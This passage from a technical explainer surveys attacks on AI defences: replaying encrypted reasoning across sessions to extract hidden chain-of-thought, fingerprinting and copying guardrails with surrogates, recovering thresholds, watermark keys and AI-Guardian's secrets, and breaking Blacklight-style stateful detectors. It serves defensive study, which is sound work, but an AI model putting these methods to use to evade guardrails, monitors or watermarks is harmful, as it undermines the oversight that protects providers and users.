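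Johnson's article, published the same day, mentions a request to Moonshot for comment but no reply. In July, two months before OpenAI's accusation, Moonshot had denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model. That denial concerned how Moonshot built a model, so it doesn't address the claim about who sent the requests.

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation, claiming that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning and that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, claims that Moonshot answered some of its own customers' requests with Claude and kept the results for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved the encrypted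 reasoning and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn it back into readable text. Anthropic calls these "cross-session replay attacks".

Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3 the opening words of reasoning they had extracted from Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi's subsequent reasoning and answer shifted towards Claude's style, whereas another model, Inkling, showed no comparable effect. We would expect this if Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's output, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got any such output or whether it included decrypted reasoning. It also has no bearing on OpenAI's models.

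The case against Moonshot therefore rests mostly on claims by two competitors who have access to logs nobody else can inspect. There is much stronger evidence that the method works, because independent researchers carried it out and OpenAI confirmed the weakness.

Hidden reasoning can also be extracted directly from a stronger model, without replay. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, in a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. An unnamed lab tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the lab reused the few that succeeded.

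### Storing reasoning on the server or binding it to its context

One remedy is for the provider to store the reasoning and give the customer only a reference number. Published logs would then contain nothing to decrypt. The provider has to pay for the storage, and customers who don't want it to retain their data may object. The server must also check which user is sending the number and which model will receive the reasoning. Otherwise, an attacker who has the number can carry out the same attack by sending it in place of the encrypted block.

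The other remedy leaves the block with the customer but binds it to its context, as in the example of the account number. According to Panfilov and colleagues, this is largely what providers did: they tightened the checks so that, for instance, a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. Each restriction stops a different kind of reuse:

| The server requires the same | This stops | This doesn't stop |
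|---|---|---|
| User | Reading blocks from strangers' logs, or planting blocks in their sessions | Attackers extracting reasoning from blocks they received themselves |
| Conversation | Moving a block into a new conversation set up to extract it | Switching to a weaker model later in the same conversation |
| Model | Having a weaker model read a stronger model's block | Getting the stronger model to repeat its own reasoning |

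Binding each encrypted reasoning block to the user who received it is enough to protect customers' secrets. To prevent distillation, a provider also has to restrict which model can read the block, because the distiller is usually that user.

These restrictions are somewhat inconvenient for customers. If a block works with only one model, a customer who switches to a cheaper one loses the reasoning so far. Binding a block to a conversation is awkward for a server that stores nothing, since it has to identify the conversation from what the customer sends. The server could compute a fingerprint of the earlier messages and include it in the associated data, but then editing or shortening those messages would invalidate the block.

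New rules for new blocks also don't protect the blocks already in public logs. To protect those, the server has to reject old blocks, for example by retiring the key that encrypted them. Even then, anyone who has already decrypted a block still has its contents.

OpenAI says that it closed the pathway that let someone holding another user's block recover its contents, and that it strengthened protections across users, workspaces, organizations and model families. It also added a check that withholds output that seems to expose reasoning. As of September, OpenAI still had to ensure that copies of its models hosted by partner companies had the same protections. If a partner's server accepts the same blocks under looser rules, attackers can take the blocks there, much as DROWN's attackers took recorded traffic to an old mail server.

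Panfilov and colleagues point out that even perfect binding does not fully hide the reasoning, because the model that produced it has to read it again to continue, and an attacker can try to get that model to repeat it.

### OpenAI's test of its new safeguards

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an internal test of that remaining kind of attack, in which attackers try to recover reasoning that a model generated while answering an earlier prompt. The average attack success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards.

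Six AI models wrote the attacks and adapted them to the replies, according to OKDiario. In a second test, they targeted the reasoning behind the request the model was currently answering, and the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

The drop is large, but its cause isn't clear, because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards at the same time. The new model may be better at refusing, the filters may catch more, or the API may accept less. OpenAI says it's also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model before and after those changes would help separate the causes.

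OpenAI also reports the 0.2% as a success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra. That figure doesn't show how a weaker model would handle Astra's encrypted reasoning, which was the weakness the researchers had exploited. A test of this would present encrypted blocks from Astra to every other model that OpenAI and its partners run, and report the success rate for each. If the server rejects every block, the rate should be zero however the attacker words the request.

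Automated attackers also can't represent everything that people will try. OpenAI ran the test itself, and no outside group has reported repeating it.

The practical effect of a 0.2% success rate depends on the number of attempts and on what the attacker wants. If that rate applied to each of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw on those two days in July, about 32 would succeed, compared with 8,640 at the old rate. The real numbers would be lower if each attack in the test took several requests. Thirty-two pieces of reasoning would help little in training a competing model, but one may be enough for an attacker who wants the dangerous details that a model worked out before refusing to answer.

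## Identifying and copying a defence by querying it

In the attacks on encrypted reasoning, a model wrote out the secret almost word for word. A guardrail's rules don't appear in its output, so an attacker has to infer them from what it blocks and allows. It helps to know first which defence the target runs and how its owner has configured it. If the defence is public, the attacker can download it. If it is private, they can train a surrogate on its decisions and develop attacks against the surrogate.

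### Inferring a model's design

A model's replies can reveal much about how its developer built and trained it. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, using small classifiers that read handwritten digits. They trained thousands of these, varying 12 attributes such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used for training. They sent 100 images to each of 5,000 classifiers and trained a "metamodel" to predict the attributes from the replies. They then tested the metamodel on 1,000 classifiers they had not used to train it.

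Random guessing gets 34.9% of the attributes right on average. The metamodel's accuracy depended on what the unknown classifier returned for each image:

| Reply to each of the 100 images | Average accuracy over 12 attributes |
|---|---|
| The most likely digit | 39.5% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| A probability for each digit | 73.4% |
| Scores for each digit, with specially designed images | 80.1% |

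When the metamodel of Oh and colleagues saw only the most likely digit for each of 100 queries, it beat guessing by less than five points, because good classifiers nearly all give the same correct answer. Their conclusion that 100 single labels already reveal a great deal is true when the label is the least likely digit, which a service has little reason to return.

An attacker can learn more from a single label by designing the image they send. The researchers used the classifiers they had trained to design images that, for example, a classifier with a max-pooling layer (a common component that condenses an image) would label "1" and one without it would label "0". One such image revealed with 94.8% accuracy whether an unknown classifier had the layer. Almost all the work took place on the attacker's own models, and the target received only one query, so limiting queries to it would have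 made no difference.

The attacker's models have to resemble the target. When the unknown classifiers had more layers than any in the training set, or differed in some similar way, the best metamodel kept between 70% and 92% of its advantage over guessing. But all the classifiers had learned from the same collection of digits. *DREAM* (2023) argues that an attacker usually can't get the target's training data, and proposes a metamodel that doesn't need it.

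Oh and colleagues also tested 19 public photo classifiers from five design families. With 100 queries, the metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Knowing the family made attacks only slightly more effective. The target misclassified 82.2% of images altered to fool several families at once, and 85.7% of images tailored to the predicted family. These classifiers already misclassified about 30% of unaltered images.

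### Finding out how a system processes its inputs

A system may crop, shrink or compress a picture before its classifier sees it. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022) that a single processing step could force standard attacks to alter an image up to seven times as much to fool the system.

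Their method for identifying the step starts with two images that get different labels even though they differ in only one pixel, by the smallest possible amount. Both images lie right at the classifier's boundary, so a small further change is likely to give them the same label. The attacker then guesses a setting, such as shrinking to 224 pixels, and changes both images in ways that this setting would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so both labels stay the same. Otherwise, some of the change reaches the classifier and will probably alter a label.

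Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, where they could check their answers against the published settings. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a compression setting took 70. Identifying the resizing setting took 632 if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but 49 if they considered only settings that at least two public models used. Knowledge of other models therefore cut the number of queries by more than 90%. The attacker uses most of the remaining 49 to find the pair of images.

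Knowing the setting helps an attacker more when the processing discards more of the image. In one test with large images, an attack that ignored the resizing had to alter them about 4.6 times as much as it would have on a classifier without processing. An attacker who knew the setting needed almost no extra alteration. Cropping removes only the edges of a picture, and ignoring it increased the alteration needed by no more than 16%.

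Guessing works only if the true setting is on the attacker's list, so an unusual secret setting offers some protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested this on Magika, which reads only selected bytes of each file. Attacks developed on the released version succeeded much less often against a target that read different bytes. But they succeeded nearly every time once the attacker changed files more heavily than the target was trained to handle.

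### Identifying the guardrail

An attacker querying a chatbot may not know whether it has a separate guardrail, because the model also refuses requests by itself and the two kinds of refusal can look almost identical. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) distinguishes them by the wording and timing of the replies and by details of the web traffic. It reports 100% accuracy in detecting guardrails and an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 98% in identifying which categories of content a guardrail blocks. Mindgard, a security company that did the work with Lancaster University, says the method requires no knowledge of the model, the guardrail or the system's architecture.

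An attacker may also be able to tell which guardrail a system uses. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use prompts tailored to particular guardrails and measure how well the system's behaviour matches each one. They tested four open-source guardrails, placed before or after Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and identified them with perfect accuracy in several scenarios. They say the method also recognizes guardrails made by retraining one of the originals.

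Choosing among four known candidates takes at most 2 bits of information, so a perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. The method also can't identify a guardrail that a company built for itself and never released. But once attackers identify a public guardrail, they can download its weights and study it with white-box access and no query limit. They may still have to find the threshold its owner chose, but they don't need to train a surrogate.

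Customers can use similar techniques to check that they are getting the model they pay for. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a provider has secretly replaced the advertised model with a compressed or retrained version. A test like this might also help an attacker confirm that two services run the same model.

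### Training a surrogate on the target's replies

If the defence is private, the attacker can try to imitate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced a way to do this with classifiers that return only labels:

1. The attacker collects a few typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. They ask the target to label the inputs and train a surrogate on the answers.
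3. For each input, they calculate which small change would most affect the surrogate's answer, and they add the changed input to the collection.
4. They ask the target to label the new inputs, retrain the surrogate and repeat.

Step 3 directs the queries to places where the surrogate's answer is changing, which is where it most needs correcting. When the researchers used random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. The number and type of layers in the surrogate mattered relatively little. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

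Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to train a surrogate for a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a commercial service. They then altered images until the surrogate misclassified them, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the same images. The figures for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google were 96.19% and 88.94%. (A later section explains why attacks carry over from a surrogate.) The researchers wanted the surrogate's decision boundary to be close to the target's and were not trying to make the surrogate accurate. The misclassification rate directly tests whether the boundary was close enough for an attack.

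### A surrogate for a chatbot's guardrail

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* extends this approach to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The surrogate is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small public language model. The researchers gave it thousands of prompts from two collections, one of jailbreaks and one of prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that a model processes.

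The surrogate answers each prompt, and the attacker asks the chatbot to rate the answer from 0 to 6. The attacker then uses reinforcement learning to train the surrogate to get higher ratings. The attacker also picks out the prompts on which the surrogate's and chatbot's answers differ most. The surrogate combines or rewrites these to make new training prompts, so later rounds concentrate on the disagreements.

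The researchers report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees. They mention the cost in connection with 600 rounds of training against ChatGPT on the injection prompts, and it excludes the four graphics processors they used. Because the cost is given in dollars, not queries, it doesn't show whether a given query limit would have stopped them.

#### What the 0.92 measures

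The researchers measured the 92% rate with multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The rate does not measure how often the surrogate and the chatbot's guardrail block and allow the same messages, because a surrogate could agree with ChatGPT about ethics and still block different messages.

The Llama model could also have agreed before the attack began. Its developer trained it to be harmless, as other developers trained their chatbots, and such models probably give many of the same answers to ethical questions. To know how much the attack contributed, we would need the same model's score from before the attack, which the paper's discussion of the result doesn't give.

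Other measurements in the paper are closer to what a guardrail does. The researchers had a public safety classifier, LlamaGuard, score how harmful the answers to the jailbreak prompts were. A perfect copy would have the same score as the chatbot:

| Chatbot | Chatbot's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 |

The ChatGPT surrogate did better than surrogates made with two older copying methods, but its score was still eight times ChatGPT's. On the injection prompts, the scores were closer together. When GPT-4o judged those answers instead, it rated all three surrogates slightly less harmful than the chatbots they were meant to imitate. A surrogate that refuses more than the original is also a poor guide to what the original allows.

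The rating scheme may explain the extra caution. If a prompt is harmful, any answer that contains a refusal gets at least 3 of the 6 points, whether or not the chatbot would have refused. The remaining points depend partly on how closely the answer resembles what the chatbot would have said. Training therefore rewards refusing in general as well as resembling the chatbot.

The researchers also tested how well the surrogates separated malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 90%, and the surrogates missed between 15% and 27% of the malicious prompts. These figures appear to measure agreement with the dataset's labels, not with the chatbots' decisions. If a surrogate and a guardrail each classify 90% of the prompts correctly, they could still disagree on as many as 20%.

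For progress during training, the paper defines

LP = (victim's score − base score) / (surrogate's score − base score)

where the scores measure harmfulness and the base score is presumably that of the untrained surrogate. This fraction is upside down. Suppose the base score is 0.6, the victim's is 0.2 and the surrogate has reached 0.5. It has covered a quarter of the distance, but the formula gives 4. The reported values rise from 0.73 to 1.0 as training continues, which suggests that the researchers computed the inverse and misprinted the definition.

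#### Agreement near the boundary

Even a true 92% agreement on blocking decisions could be of little use to an attacker. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test messages are clearly harmless or clearly harmful, and 100 are borderline. A surrogate that gets all the clear cases right and guesses at random on the rest agrees with the guardrail on about 950 messages. But the attacker starts with a message the guardrail blocks and changes it as little as possible until the surrogate allows it. This produces a borderline message, on which the surrogate is no better than chance.

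An attacker can compensate by moving further past the surrogate's boundary. The heavier changes to files did this with Magika. This is harder with text, because changing a message too much may lose the attacker's original request. The attacker can also try several messages. If half the messages that pass the surrogate also pass the guardrail, the attacker needs two attempts on average, so even a mediocre surrogate can save many queries.

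Papernot and colleagues avoided the problem by sending the altered images to the target and counting how many it misclassified. The equivalent test for a guardrail would be to develop messages on the surrogate and count how many the real guardrail allowed. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* does not report this number, so its results show that a surrogate can copy some of a chatbot's safety behaviour cheaply, but not that the surrogate helps anyone get past the guardrail.

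### Copying the guardrail or the model

The surrogate may not have been imitating a separate guardrail. Its ratings came from the chatbot, which judged whether an answer seemed safe and resembled its own. A filter in front of the chatbot could have influenced the training by blocking some requests, but the attack has no step for distinguishing the filter's blocks from the model's refusals. The researchers' definition of "guardrail" includes safety behaviour built into the model, so the surrogate would still count as imitating one. But the difference matters for an attack on a second product, which might use the same filter with a different model.

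In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed WildGuard, a public guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models and sent 100 disguised harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of each 100. The models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for only 41–45% of the refusals. An attacker who trained a surrogate on all the refusals would have learned more about the models than about WildGuard.

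The guardrail's share of refusals can fall to zero. When the researchers put plainly written harmful requests into images, the two text-only guardrails they tested blocked none of them. One system that combined a model with a text-only guardrail still refused 91 of 100 such requests, but every refusal came from the model. A surrogate trained on those replies would contain no information about the guardrail, however well it predicted the system's behaviour.

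Zhang and colleagues could tell the guardrail's refusals from the model's because they ran the guardrail themselves and knew the exact message it returned. An outside attacker doesn't know that message and would first need a method like Hackett and Garraghan's. Even then, the attacker can't see how the model would have responded to a blocked message, because the message never reaches the model.

The mixture of guardrail blocks and model refusals doesn't hinder an attack on the product that supplied the replies, because the attacker has to get past both the guardrail and the model anyway. It becomes a problem when the attacker targets a second product that shares only one of them. If the second product has the same guardrail but a different model, it may accept messages that the first model refused, so the attacker could discard messages that would have worked.

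### Using the copy against a second product

An attacker might copy one product's guardrail and use the copy to attack another product, but *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* did not test this. The researchers tested transfer only between types of prompt. They trained a surrogate on jailbreak prompts and measured how well it separated malicious injection prompts from harmless ones, or the reverse. Papernot and colleagues likewise attacked the services whose labels they had collected. Oh and colleagues did use known models to attack an unknown one, but those were image classifiers without guardrails. It is therefore an inference that copying one chatbot's guardrail would help an attack on another.

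The inference is strongest when both products run the same guardrail with the same settings. The attacker can then develop messages on the surrogate and check them on the source, which runs the real guardrail, before sending anything to the target, so the surrogate doesn't have to be accurate near the boundary. If only one message in ten gets past the source's guardrail, the attacker needs about ten queries to the source for each one they send to the target. A detector on the target that stores earlier queries would have no record of the failed ones.

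The check is less reliable if the source's own model refuses a message that its guardrail allowed, because the attacker may mistake the refusal for a block. It is also less reliable if the two guardrails are similar but not identical, since a message that passes one may fail the other.

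## Keys, random seeds and thresholds shared between models

Copying a guardrail's boundary can take thousands of queries, and the copy is still rough. Other defences rely on a single value, such as a key, a threshold or a random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). The risk depends on whether queries can extract the value, whether its owner can replace it, and whether several models share it.

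### Finding a threshold by halving the range

Suppose a filter gives each message a risk score and blocks every message above a secret threshold, which has 256 possible settings. An attacker who can write messages with a chosen score first sends one with a score in the middle of the range. The message passes only if the threshold is in the upper half, so the reply rules out half the settings. Each further reply halves the remaining range, so 8 replies identify the threshold.

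If a second model has the same threshold as the first, an attacker who has found the first needs no more queries to find the second. An attacker who isn't sure the two match can check with two queries, one just below the threshold and one just above. If the second model's owner chose a threshold independently, the attacker needs another 8 replies to find it. Finding the thresholds of ten models therefore takes 8 replies if they all share one and 80 if each was chosen independently.

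Noise increases the number of queries the search needs. Suppose each reply is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. One wrong reply sends the search into the wrong half, so 8 replies now find the threshold only 43% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93% but takes 40 queries. Asking seven times raises it to 98% and takes 56. A more efficient search could use fewer, but by Fano's inequality, any search needs at least 14 queries to succeed 95% of the time.

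But noise doesn't stop a known threshold from carrying over to another model. If the second model has the same threshold, the attacker only has to repeat a check a few times to confirm it, whereas finding an independent threshold takes another 40 queries, compared with 8 without noise. Noise and separate thresholds therefore work better together than either does alone.

Repeating a message helps the attacker only if the model draws new noise for each reply. If the model computes the noise from the message and a fixed seed, the same message always gets the same answer, right or wrong, and the attacker has to vary the message. A second model with the same threshold and a different seed would make its mistakes on different messages, so comparing the two models' replies would expose some of the errors.

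### AI-Guardian's mask, pattern and permutation

Zhu, Zhang and Chen's *AI-Guardian* (2023) was a defence against slightly altered images that make a classifier give the wrong label. It had three secret parts: a mask that selected pixels, a pattern that replaced them, and a permutation that swapped the labels. The designers trained the classifier to label ordinary images correctly but give the swapped label when the pattern was present, so that a "3" with the pattern might be labelled "7". The server added the pattern to every incoming image, ran the classifier and swapped the label back. An alteration that fooled the classifier on ordinary images was supposed to fail once the server added the pattern.

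The designers reported that this cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% and reduced accuracy on normal images by only 0.9%. They found that existing methods could not recover the pattern, and listed the need to keep it secure as a limitation.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three parts. Like the designers, he assumed that the attacker had the classifier's weights and could query the defended version for its scores. To find the mask, he compared the scores for a blank image with the scores for the same image with one pixel changed. If the scores were identical, the server must have overwritten that pixel. This takes one query per pixel and one for the blank image, or 785 queries for the 28-by-28-pixel images of digits that he used.

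Carlini found the permutation without querying the defended version. Because the same weights had learned both sets of labels, an image was unusually easy to push from its true label to its swapped one, and he could look for these easy changes in the undefended classifier. He then adjusted a trial pattern until the classifier reproduced the scores he had already collected.

Carlini tested each step on 100 models and recovered the secret perfectly every time. Against the models that the designers had released, he could force a wrong label of his choice 92% of the time, which reduced robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%. The designers acknowledged that the attack worked. The published weights revealed much of the secret, although the designers had argued that an attacker would need to hack the server to get the pattern. Carlini mentions another version that used no queries to the defended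 model and could almost replace this one, though it worked less well.

Replacing the secret is also hard, because the classifier has learned it and would have to be retrained. The designers never defined the set of patterns to choose from and only suggested trying different ones. Carlini points out that an owner therefore can't generate a new secret mechanically, as one can with a cryptographic key.

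Each of Carlini's test models had its own secret, so his results don't cover reuse. But if an operator trained several models with the same mask, pattern and permutation, 785 queries to one of them would expose the secret they share. As in the earlier example of a shared random vector, this would matter most if the target returned only labels and another model returned scores, because changing a single pixel rarely changes the label.

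### Watermark keys

A text watermark lets a developer recognize text that its model wrote. In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens seed a random choice of "green" tokens, which the model is then more likely to pick next. The detector uses the same key to find and count the green tokens in a text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, a 400-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens. Fewer than one such text in 1,000 would contain 128 or more, so a count that high is good evidence of a watermark.

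In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) worked out the marking rules without learning the key. They collected 30,000 replies to ordinary prompts from a watermarked model and counted which tokens followed which. They gave the same prompts to a model of their own that had no watermark. If a token followed certain words much more often in the watermarked text than in the other model's text, it was probably green (favored by the watermark) after those words.

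The scheme they mainly studied uses three preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are a trillion combinations, and almost none of them appear in the sample often enough to count. But one of the three often determines the green list by itself, so the researchers could fill many of the gaps with counts for single tokens. Without this shortcut, the average success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%.

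With the learned rules, the researchers' own model could write text that the detector attributed to the watermarked model. Over 80% of these forgeries were of acceptable quality and passed a detector set to raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 texts. The rules also helped an ordinary paraphrasing program remove the watermark from long texts, raising its success rate from almost zero to more than 80%. The 30,000 replies would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 were enough for similar results. The watermarked models were small Llama models, and the researchers knew of no company that was watermarking chatbot text at the time.

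#### Replacing or sharing the key

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the attack on four different keys, and between 73% and 85% of the forgeries succeeded. Changing the key makes the stolen rules useless for new text, but an attacker can learn the new rules just as easily. The detector also still needs the old key to recognize older text, so an attacker can keep forging text that seems to date from before the change.

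The researchers did not test whether rules learned from one model work for another with the same key. They probably would if both models divide text into the same tokens, because the green list depends on the key and the preceding tokens, not on the model. The forgeries also suggest this, since the attacker generated them with a different model, using rules learned from the target. If a company used one key for all its models, an attacker could collect replies from the cheapest and forge the watermark of the most expensive. With separate keys, the attacker would need thousands of replies from each model.

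When models use separate keys, the detector has to test each text against every key, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. A company with ten keys that wants at most one false alarm per 1,000 texts has to limit each key to about one per 10,000.

A public detector would be another oracle for the attacker. In the main experiments, the attacker couldn't query the detector. When the researchers let the attacker write five versions of each text and choose one using the detector's yes/no replies, 98–100% of the forgeries succeeded.

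#### Later defences and attacks

One possible defence is to pick one of several keys at random for each reply. Jovanović and colleagues tested this with four keys and the same total of 30,000 replies. Although the attacker had only about 7,500 replies per key, 68% of the forgeries succeeded on one set of prompts and 73% on another.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports better results with random keys and a detector adjusted so that the extra keys don't cause more false alarms. It claims this "significantly reduces" forgery by known attacks. The results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the newer defence also changes the detector. Success against known attacks also doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed to defeat it.

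Another option is to make the green list depend on more of the preceding text. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce a watermark based on a short stretch of text, but has much more difficulty with one based on a long stretch. But changing one word then changes more of the green lists, so paraphrasing removes the watermark more easily. Jovanović and colleagues found in 2024 that a scheme that always used all three preceding tokens was harder to forge than the others, but the ordinary paraphrasing program removed it about 80% of the time without any stolen rules.

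Attackers can also forge watermarks by distilling the target's output, as in *DITTO* (2025). *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) sets a stricter standard for defences, which is that no efficient attacker should be able to forge the watermark, even one that can query the detector. A company that offers a public detector needs at least this much protection.

### Detectors that reject similar queries

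An attacker who queries a classifier to find an altered image that fools it usually sends thousands of slightly different versions of the image. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a detector for these near-duplicates. The detector rounds the pixel values, divides the image into many overlapping strips and computes a hash of each, a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the strip. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If more than about half of them match the fingerprint of an earlier image, it rejects the query.

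An attacker might want to know two values in Blacklight, the salt and the threshold. The salt is a random value that goes into every hash so that attackers can't compute an image's fingerprint themselves. The owner replaces it whenever the stored fingerprints are cleared, for instance once a day. The threshold is the number of hashes that must match before Blacklight rejects an image. Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and that rejecting the detected queries reduced the attack success rate to zero.

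Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke Blacklight and three similar detectors. An attacker learns from each rejection that two queries were too similar. The researchers varied how much their queries differed, measured how many the detector rejected, and kept halving the range until they found the smallest difference that usually passed. They sent several queries at each step because the changes to the image were random, which made a single reply unreliable, much like the attacker with the noisy threshold. They then ran standard attacks with queries at least that far apart and replaced any that the detector rejected.

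The researchers tested six attacks against Blacklight on three image collections. On each collection, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. One attack needed about 900 queries against an undefended classifier and about 1,540 against Blacklight. The extra queries would cost less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest additional cost in their tests was about $18.

This attack works without revealing the salt, so replacing the salt every day doesn't undo what the attacker has learned about the threshold. Changing the threshold helps only a little, because the attacker can measure it again. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, it wrongly rejected 0.9% of normal images instead of 0.2%, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with another detector, one attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

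Owners also have to limit false alarms, which narrows their choice of thresholds, so separate companies could easily end up with the same one. Li and colleagues used nearly identical default settings for four different classifiers. Companies that install such a detector and keep its defaults share a threshold even if they have no contact with each other.

Feng and colleagues did not test whether measurements from one model help against another. Such measurements would probably give only a rough estimate for the target, because the smallest difference between queries that avoids rejection depends on the image and the attack method as well as the threshold. But an attacker who started with a good estimate would have fewer queries rejected by the target, which would matter most if its owner bans accounts for sending similar queries.

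If a supplier put the same salt in every copy of its software, a malicious customer who inspected one copy could compute fingerprints for all of them. They could then check whether two images were too similar without sending either to the target.

### Randomness drawn afresh for each query

The secrets in all three defences stay the same long enough for an attacker to learn them. If a defence draws a new random value for each query, an attacker who works out one value can't use it on the next query, let alone on another model. But these defences can't use a completely new secret each time, because something else has to match it:

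| Secret | Why it has to last | What replacing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Guardian's mask, pattern and permutation | The classifier learned them in training | Retraining the classifier |
| Watermark key | The detector needs it to recognize earlier text | Using a new key for new text and keeping the old one for detection |
| Blacklight's salt | Fingerprints with different salts don't match | Discarding the stored fingerprints |

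A threshold can change with every query, but the rule for choosing it usually stays the same. Suppose the filter in the first example picks a new threshold between 90 and 110 for each message. Learning that the last threshold was 97 doesn't help an attacker with the next message, but by sending enough messages, the attacker can discover that scores below 90 always pass. This also holds for any other model that uses the same range. To keep the discovery from applying to other models, the owners would have to choose different ranges as well as different random numbers.

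An attacker may also be able to find an input that works for most of the random values without learning any of them. Carlini criticized AI-Guardian's designers for not testing such attacks, which average over the possible secrets.

Feng and colleagues considered a detector that answers suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them. They expected that an attacker could recognize the random labels by studying how the replies varied. A random label could also give the attacker the misclassification they wanted without any change to the image. Feng and colleagues did not measure how well such a detector would work.

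## When an attack developed on one model works on another

Even if two models share no key, seed or threshold, an attack developed on one may work on the other because the models learned similar things.

### The gradient calculation

An image classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. An attacker with white-box access to the target, B, can calculate B's gradient and follow it, but one with white-box access only to the source, A, has to follow A's gradient and hope that B's loss rises too.

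If the attacker changes the image by a step of length r along A's gradient, then

rise in B's loss ≈ r · ‖∇L_B‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇L_B‖ is the length of B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose r = 0.5, ‖∇L_B‖ = 4 and cos θ = 0.3. B's loss then rises by about 0.6. With white-box access to B, the attacker would follow B's own gradient, so cos θ would be 1 and the rise would be 2.0. To get the same rise from A's gradient, the attacker needs a step more than three times as long, which changes the image more visibly.

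A cosine of 0.3 is still far better than chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about 0.003. A random step of the same length would therefore change B's loss by only about 0.005.

The formula is reliable only while B's gradient stays roughly constant along the step. Attacks therefore transfer best when the two models' gradients point in similar directions and the target's loss changes smoothly.

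### Ordinary and robust image classifiers

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how much the choice of surrogate matters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some of the classifiers were ordinary, and others were robust, meaning their developers had trained them on altered images so they would label such images correctly.

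The table shows the share of images whose label changed under two of the attacks. GHOST uses one surrogate and never queries the target, while BASES combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each using the target's outputs.

| Attack | Target | With ordinary surrogates | With robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Ordinary classifier | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST | Very robust classifier | 0.53% | 8.16% |
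| BASES | Ordinary classifier | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Very robust classifier | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Across all the attacks, robust surrogates raised success against robust targets by an average of about 6.4 percentage points but lowered it against the ordinary target by about 35 points. The researchers also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found, as the formula predicts, that the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

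Even with well-matched surrogates, no attack changed more than about one label in eight on the very robust classifier. This may be because training on altered images also shortens the target's gradient, which by the formula would make the loss rise less. Suppose that a better surrogate raises cos θ from 0.1 to 0.3, but the target's gradient has length 1 instead of 4. The rise in the loss triples from 0.05 to 0.15 but is still only a quarter of the 0.6 in the first example. The comparison of gradients can't confirm this explanation because cosines measure only direction, not length.

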